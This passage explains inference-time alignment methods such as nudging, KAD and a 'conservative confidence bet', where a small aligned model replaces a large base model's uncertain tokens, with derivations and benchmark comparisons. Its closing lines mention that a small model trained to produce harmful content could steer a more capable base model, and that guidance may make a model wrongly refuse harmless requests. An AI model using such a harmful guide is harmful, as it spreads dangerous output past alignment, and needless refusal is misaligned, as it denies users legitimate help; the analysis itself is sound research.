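The harm from wrongly rejecting a good answer depends on what the system does next. If it drops the answer, as in speculative rejection, it loses 40% of good answers. A large batch can compensate, because if the errors are independent, at least one of five good answers survives 99% of the time. But if all five share an opening that the reward model scores low, the system may lose them all.

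If every good continuation is equally likely to be rejected, redrawing makes up for wrongly rejecting a good step. The replacement comes from the same distribution as the step it replaces, so the errors only add time. Ten good steps take about 10.5 draws instead of 10.

Redrawing biases the answer when the checks wrongly reject some kinds of good continuation more often than others. Suppose half of the good continuations at each step are cautious and half are confident, and the checks wrongly reject 10% of the cautious ones and none of the confident ones. They wrongly reject only 5% of good continuations overall, but after ten steps an entirely confident answer is 1.67 times as likely as it would be without the checks, and an entirely cautious one is 0.58 times as likely.

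A second bias arises because redrawing a step keeps everything before it. Suppose half of all openings lead to a correct answer 90% of the time and the other half only 10%, but both kinds pass the first check. The final check accepts every correct ending and 5% of wrong ones. If the system restarts from the beginning after each failure, 95% of the answers it returns are correct. If it keeps the opening and redraws only the ending, 84% are correct, because half of its answers start from a weak opening and repeated attempts let more wrong endings through. To avoid this loss, the first check would have to accept each opening with a probability proportional to its chance of passing the final check, which requires an accurate value function.

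Madhow and colleagues bound the total bias that errors in the value estimates cause in step-by-step sampling from the KL-regularized target. The bound grows with the square root of the sum of the mean squared errors at each step, so it is about three times as large for ten equally inaccurate steps as for one.

Step length also affects accuracy. With SSR and Qwen3-14B, steps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens gave an accuracy of about 64%, while steps of 256 or 512 tokens gave about 54.5%, no better than a single unchecked answer. Xiong and colleagues point to the larger number of decisions as a reason for the lower accuracy with short steps. Short steps may also give the model too little text to judge. At 8,192 tokens, accuracy fell to 62.2%, probably because the system intervened too late.

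An operator can measure accumulated error by running the complete procedure on known good answers and counting how many pass every check. Einbinder and colleagues calibrate their filter this way, counting a safe answer as changed even if the filter rejects only one of its tokens. Separate counts for cautious and confident answers, or for common and unusual solution methods, would also show whether redrawing is likely to favor one kind.

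## Using a small aligned model as the proxy

Einbinder and colleagues' token filter replaces a rejected token with another draw from the same reference model. This helps little if the reference model rarely produces the kind of answer people want. In the methods that Hammal and colleagues study, a small aligned model replaces the large model's rejected tokens and serves as the proxy in place of a reward score.

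The large model here is a base model, which has been pretrained on a large text collection but has had no instruction or preference training. Base models can often answer a question but don't answer it in a useful way. In an example from *Nudging*, the question is how many slices of apple three people ate. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model added 1 + 1 + 1, answered 3 and began writing the question out again. When a 7-billion-parameter chat model supplied some of the words, the answer started by introducing a step-by-step solution and reached the correct total of 6.

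The method is appealing because aligning a small model takes much less compute than aligning a large one. *KAD* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2025) cites the Tülu 3 models, whose reinforcement learning stage took 520 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters and 11,776 at 405 billion.

### Sampling each token in three steps

Let p_v be the probability that the large base model gives to token v after the text so far, and q*_v the probability that the small aligned model gives it. Hammal and colleagues show that several methods generate each token in the same way:

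1. Draw a draft token w from the large model's distribution, p.
2. Reject the draft with probability μ_w, which depends on the rejection criterion.
3. If the draft passes, output it. Otherwise, draw a token from the small model's distribution, q*, and output that.

The probability of ending up with token v is therefore:

π(v) = p_v · (1 − μ_v) + α · q*_v, where α = Σ_w p_w · μ_w

The first term is the chance that the draft is v and passes. The second is the chance α that the system rejects a draft, times the chance that the small model then supplies v.

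Ordinary rejection sampling keeps drawing from the reference model until a candidate passes. Here the system doesn't check the replacement, so each token takes at most two draws, and the small model may return the same token the system just rejected. This method also lacks best-of-N's limit on how much likelier an answer can become, because the small model can supply a token that the large model would almost never write.

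### Three criteria for rejecting a draft

Three of the methods use a fixed rule, so μ_v is always 0 or 1:

| Method | Reject draft token v when |
|---|---|
| Nudging | max_w p_w < λ |
| Dual KAD | p_v < λ |
| Conservative confidence bet | p_v < max_w q*_w − λ |

Nudging uses only the large model's highest token probability, so at a given position it either accepts every possible draft or rejects them all. Dual KAD uses the probability of the drafted token. The rules agree when the draft is the large model's most likely token. They differ when the large model is confident but drafts an unlikely token, which nudging keeps and dual KAD replaces.

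Hammal and colleagues propose a new rule, the conservative confidence bet, which compares the draft's probability with the highest probability the small model gives any token, minus a margin λ. A larger λ makes nudging and KAD reject more drafts but makes the conservative confidence bet reject fewer.

The original version of nudging replaces a whole word at a time. *Nudging* explains that when the Llama 2 chat model supplied only the token "Sure", the base model often completed it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Replacing whole words also makes it possible to combine models with different vocabularies, whereas the formulas above require both models to use the same tokens.

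### Deferral as a knapsack problem

KAD stands for knapsack approximation deferral. In the KAD paper, Hammal and colleagues derive both nudging and their own rule from one optimization problem. Each token has a loss ℓ(v), which measures the large model's uncertainty about it. Rejecting the token removes this loss but uses up part of a budget b, the largest share of probability that the system may hand over to the small model. The aim is to choose the tokens to reject so as to minimize:

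Σ_v P_v · ℓ(v) · (1 − d_v), subject to Σ_v P_v · d_v ≤ b

Here d_v is 1 if the system rejects token v and 0 if it keeps it, and P_v is the token's true probability. This is a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Solving it exactly can take too long when the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.

An approximation replaces the budget with a price c for each unit of probability rejected. Rejecting token v then changes the total by P_v · (c − ℓ(v)), which is an improvement whenever ℓ(v) is greater than c. If the loss is −log p_v, the system rejects tokens with p_v < e^(−c), which is the dual KAD rule with λ = e^(−c). If the loss is −log of the large model's highest probability, the result is nudging. ("Dual" is the mathematical term for the version of the problem that uses a price.)

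Another approximation keeps the budget b and rejects tokens starting with the least likely, stopping before their total probability exceeds b. With token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 and a budget of 0.4, it rejects the last two.

The optimization has no term that accounts for a bad replacement. Hammal and colleagues raise this objection to nudging and to their own earlier rule. Both methods treat the small model as an expert and ignore its errors, although it may be worse than the large model. The confidence bet at least accounts for the small model's confidence.

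### Implicit-reward decoding

Another method, which Hammal and colleagues credit to Mitchell and colleagues (2024) among others, uses the small model both before and after its alignment training. If q_v is the probability that the small base model gives to token v, the method samples from:

s_v = p_v · (q*_v / q_v) / Z, where Z = Σ_w p_w · (q*_w / q_w)

The ratio q*_v/q_v measures how much alignment training changed the small model's probability for the token, and the method applies the same change to the large model. The ratio acts as an implicit reward because, under the KL-regularized target described earlier, the aligned distribution is proportional to the original times e^(r/β). To the extent that training reached this target, the ratio therefore gives e^(r/β), up to a constant, without a reward model.

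This method does not draft and reject tokens, but the three-step sampler can reproduce its distribution if some α between 0 and 1 satisfies, for every token v:

α · q*_v ≤ s_v ≤ p_v + α · q*_v

The replacements alone give token v a probability of α · q*_v, so the target can't be lower than that. Passing drafts can add at most p_v, so the target can't be higher than the sum. When such an α exists, the rejection probability is:

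μ_v = (p_v + α · q*_v − s_v) / p_v

Hammal and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, because outside these limits μ_v would be negative or greater than 1.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The large model gives A a probability of 0.6, and alignment training raised the small model's probability for A from 0.5 to 0.8. The implicit-reward method then gives A a probability of 0.86. The three-step sampler can match this by keeping every A and rejecting 75% of the Bs.

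Now suppose the large model gives A a probability of 0.5, and alignment raised the small model's probability for A from 0.1 to 0.4. The implicit reward is much higher for A than for B, which again brings A's probability to 0.86. The three-step sampler can raise it to at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70, because even if it rejects every B, 60% of the replacements are also B. The implicit-reward method applies the change that training made in the small model, while the replacement methods use the small model's own tokens and so also bring in preferences it had before alignment. However, the implicit-reward method has to run three models at every token, including a base version of the small model that its developer may not have released.

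### When two words are equally good

Nudging and KAD treat a low probability as a sign that the large model is unsure what to write. Hammal and colleagues argue that it can instead mean that several words would be equally good. After "frameworks", a writer could introduce an example with either "like" or "such as". If the large model gives "like" and "such" a probability of 0.35 each, neither has a high probability, although both are correct.

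With λ = 0.4, nudging rejects the draft because the highest probability is only 0.35, and KAD rejects it because the draft's own probability is also 0.35. If the small model's highest probability is 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the bet's cutoff is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it keeps either word. The bet rejects a draft only when the large model picks one of the less likely tokens.

The table shows the share of drafts each rule would reject in this case and two others, with the same settings. Each of the large model's remaining tokens has a probability below 0.1.

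| Large model's likeliest tokens | Small model's top probability | Nudging | KAD | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The bet solves the ambiguity problem only if the small model's probability is also spread over several words. If the small model strongly favors "such", perhaps because of the style of its training data, the cutoff rises to 0.7 and the bet rejects both good drafts. This may happen often, since *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes aligned models as characteristically concentrating most of their probability on a few continuations.

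The last row shows another risk, which is that the small model can be confident but wrong. Suppose the large model gives the correct next digit in a calculation a probability of 0.6, and the small model gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.9. Nudging and KAD keep the correct digit, but the bet rejects it and will probably output the wrong one. Hammal and colleagues describe keeping a draft as safe when its probability is higher than the small model's best. But this is safe only if the two models' probabilities are equally reliable indicators of correctness.

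### How much of the answer the small model writes

Replacing a few of a base model's tokens could be enough to align its output if alignment training changes only a few. *Nudging* tests this by comparing base models with their aligned versions. It calls a position alignment-related if the aligned model's top token is not among the base model's three most likely tokens. With Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, the base model's highest token probability fell below a threshold of 0.5 at over 80% of alignment-related positions, but at only 11% of all positions. The aligned model's top token was among the small aligned model's three most likely tokens at 38% to 88% of alignment-related positions, depending on the model family and task.

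In the nudging experiments, which mostly used thresholds of 0.3 or 0.4, the small model usually generated about 10% of the final text. On a set of open-ended requests, its share ranged from 5.5% with Gemma 2 to 17.9% with OLMo. Most of the tokens it supplied were formatting or transition words, such as "Great", "Here" or the number of a list item. *Beyond Surface Alignment* repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model guiding a 70-billion-parameter base model and found that most replacements came early in the answer.

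Hammal and colleagues counted how many of the large model's possible tokens would pass KAD's test at each position with λ = 0.4, using OLMo 2 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. No token passed at 9.5% of positions, one passed at 88.6%, and two passed at 1.9%. More than two can't pass, because three tokens can't each have a probability of 0.4. The 9.5% are exactly the positions where nudging with the same λ would use the small model. At the other positions, nudging doesn't change the large model's distribution, while KAD still replaces unlikely drafted tokens.

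Some of KAD's advantage over nudging may therefore come from removing unlikely tokens, regardless of what replaces them. The experiments sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.7, so the large model sometimes drafted a poor token even when a much better one was available. An operator could avoid such tokens without a small model by always choosing the large model's most likely token. Neither of the papers by Hammal and colleagues compares KAD with this approach, which would help separate the benefit of guidance from the benefit of less random sampling.

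Checking each draft also takes time. In ordinary generation with OLMo 2, the large model alone produced 26.7 tokens per second, nudging 26.0 and KAD 19.4. KAD needs the small model's probabilities at almost every position, so Hammal and colleagues combined it with speculative decoding, in which the small model writes several tokens ahead and the system checks them in one pass of the large model, without changing the output distribution. This raised KAD's speed to 30.3 and nudging's to 27.0. With Qwen 3, KAD reached 21.6, compared with 26.4 for the large model alone.

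### Accuracy on five reasoning datasets

Hammal and colleagues compared the criteria on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH500 and SVAMP) and two sets of common-sense questions (ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA). They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 13 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion. The table shows average accuracy across the five datasets.

| | OLMo 2 | Qwen 3 |
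|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 34.1% | 74.1% |
| Small aligned model | 48.2% | 73.3% |
| Nudging, λ = 0.3 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Nudging, λ = 0.4 | 50.2% | 78.7% |
| Implicit reward | 53.7% | 79.4% |
| Dual KAD, λ = 0.3 | 56.5% | 80.5% |
| Dual KAD, λ = 0.4 | 57.7% | 80.3% |
| Confidence bet, λ = 0 | 56.0% | 78.4% |
| Confidence bet, λ = 0.1 | 58.4% | 79.9% |
| Confidence bet, λ = 0.2 | 58.9% | 80.5% |
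| Large aligned model | 74.1% | 82.3% |

With OLMo 2, the bet was 10.7 points more accurate than the small aligned model and 24.8 points more accurate than the large base model. Hammal and colleagues describe their results as "just under" those of the large aligned model for all models and tasks, which is fair for most of the Qwen 3 results but not for OLMo 2, where the best average is 15.2 points lower. On CommonsenseQA, the bet with λ = 0.2 scored 54.9%, compared with 76.9% for the large aligned model. An operator who has access to the large aligned model should therefore use it. The methods are for cases where no such model exists, such as when a developer has just released a new base model.

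The bet's lead over KAD is small. With OLMo 2, its average score is 1.2 points higher when each method uses its best setting. Its 3.0-point lead on MATH500 amounts to only 15 problems, and KAD was slightly ahead on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The paper reports no error bars. It also compares three settings for the bet, chosen after a search on a small subset of the data, with only two for KAD, taken from earlier work. With Qwen 3, the best averages are equal. At those settings, the bet did better on the three mathematics sets and KAD on the two common-sense sets.

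The evidence doesn't establish whether nudging or implicit-reward decoding is better in general. Here, the implicit-reward method did better with both model families. But in the *Nudging* experiments, nudging beat a version of the implicit-reward method by an average of 4.8 to 9.7 points across 11 benchmarks. That version used only each model's 100 most likely tokens. Those experiments also used different models from those here and always took the most likely token instead of sampling.

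### Relying too much on the small model

Raising λ makes nudging stricter and moves the output from the large base model's toward the small aligned model's. At λ = 0, the system keeps every draft from the base model, which remains unaligned. Near λ = 1, the small model writes almost everything, and the answer can be little better than its own output. The best λ depends on whether the small model's guidance improves the answer more than its mistakes degrade it.

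Suppose an answer has 300 tokens, and each token the small model replaces has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake from which the large model can't recover. If the small model replaces 10% of the tokens, 26% of answers contain such a mistake. If it replaces 30% of them, the share rises to 60%. The extra replacements are worthwhile only if they correct more answers than they spoil.

The experiments show signs of this trade-off. The bet rejects the most drafts at λ = 0, where its average accuracy was lower than at λ = 0.2 for both model families. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen 3, the large base model scored 76.9% without guidance, and the small aligned model scored 68.7%. The bet scored 74.7% at λ = 0, below the base model, and 79.3% at λ = 0.2. This resembles overoptimization because a stricter criterion makes answers worse, but the error comes from the small model's text instead of a reward score.

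Too little deferral can also hurt performance. With OLMo 2, nudging at λ = 0.3 averaged 45.7%, below the 48.2% of the small aligned model alone, and raising λ to 0.4 brought it to 50.2%. *Nudging* found that thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked fairly well for all three of its model families on three datasets, so λ may not need very precise tuning.

No choice of threshold can supply an ability that neither model has. *Nudging* gives the example of a request for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. The OLMo base model was uncertain at every token, so the small model wrote the whole answer and got it wrong. The Llama 2 base model alone wrote a sentence in which most words began with Y, but with guidance from the small model, the answer was "You are a helpful assistant", which does not follow the instruction.

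The small model may also be better than the large one at the task itself. On GSM8K, a 70-billion-parameter base model guided by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 68.5% accuracy, while the small model alone reached 73.3% with much less computation. *Nudging* attributes this to Meta's post-training for Llama 3, which improved skills such as mathematics as well as style. This weakens the case for nudging current models more generally. If developers teach a model to reason after pretraining, a few transition words from a small model are unlikely to give a large base model the same ability.

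The opposite mismatch occurs when the large model is a specialist. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) argues that replacing tokens works poorly when the guide lacks the base model's expertise. For example, a medical base model may be uncertain between two drug names because the case is difficult. A confidence threshold would then leave the choice to a small general model, which is poorly suited to make it. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) shows that guidance can help or harm depending on the pair of models and the task. The performance changes it plots include a gain of 0.48 and a loss of 0.33 relative to the unguided base model.

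Other recent work looks for better ways to decide when to intervene. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) notes that many methods apply token-level guidance throughout an answer, which makes the timing of interventions important. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also intervenes only at selected positions, but it uses a value model to adjust the large model's probabilities instead of taking words from a small model. The small model's lack of knowledge therefore matters less, though errors in the value model can still make these adjustments wrong.

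### What accuracy tests do not measure

Accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions does not show whether a model is harmless or honest. The papers use "alignment" narrowly. In the KAD paper, Hammal and colleagues define it as the supervised training that follows pretraining, and *Nudging* uses it mainly to mean the ability to follow instructions.

The scores are also an imperfect measure of reasoning, because they partly depend on format. The scoring software takes the last number in a mathematics answer, or the last capital letter from A to J in a multiple-choice answer. A base model that gives the right answer and then keeps writing can therefore get no credit. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model scored 19.4% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would give 20%. Guidance probably raised this score partly by getting the model to finish its answer in the expected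 form, which is a real improvement for users but not evidence of better judgment.

The KAD experiments also included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Hammal and colleagues dropped it from the later comparison because the correct option in their copy was always A. A model that tends to choose the first option would score well on it, so the earlier TruthfulQA results are weak evidence about honesty. A few averages in the later paper still include this dataset, which is why the gap between the OLMo 2 base and aligned models is 37.4 points in the text but 40.0 when calculated from the table.

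*Nudging* tested safety by having GPT-4o rate answers to dangerous requests from 1 to 5. Guidance from a small aligned model made the base models' answers considerably safer. The paper acknowledges that it did not thoroughly test whether nudging reduces hallucination or bias, or whether it can reconcile different human values.

A confidence threshold can also let unsafe answers through, because the system consults the small model only where the large model is uncertain. Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous, the large model gives a probability of 0.6 to a word that begins a helpful answer, and the small model gives a probability of 0.95 to a word that begins a refusal. Nudging and KAD with λ = 0.4 keep the large model's word. The bet with λ = 0.2 has a cutoff of 0.75, so it rejects that word and will probably start a refusal. It would do the same if the small model wrongly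 refused a harmless request. Hammal and colleagues did not test either case, so it is unclear whether the bet makes answers safer.

The method is also only as safe as the small model. *Nudging* notes that someone could train a small model to produce harmful content and use it to guide a much more capable base model.
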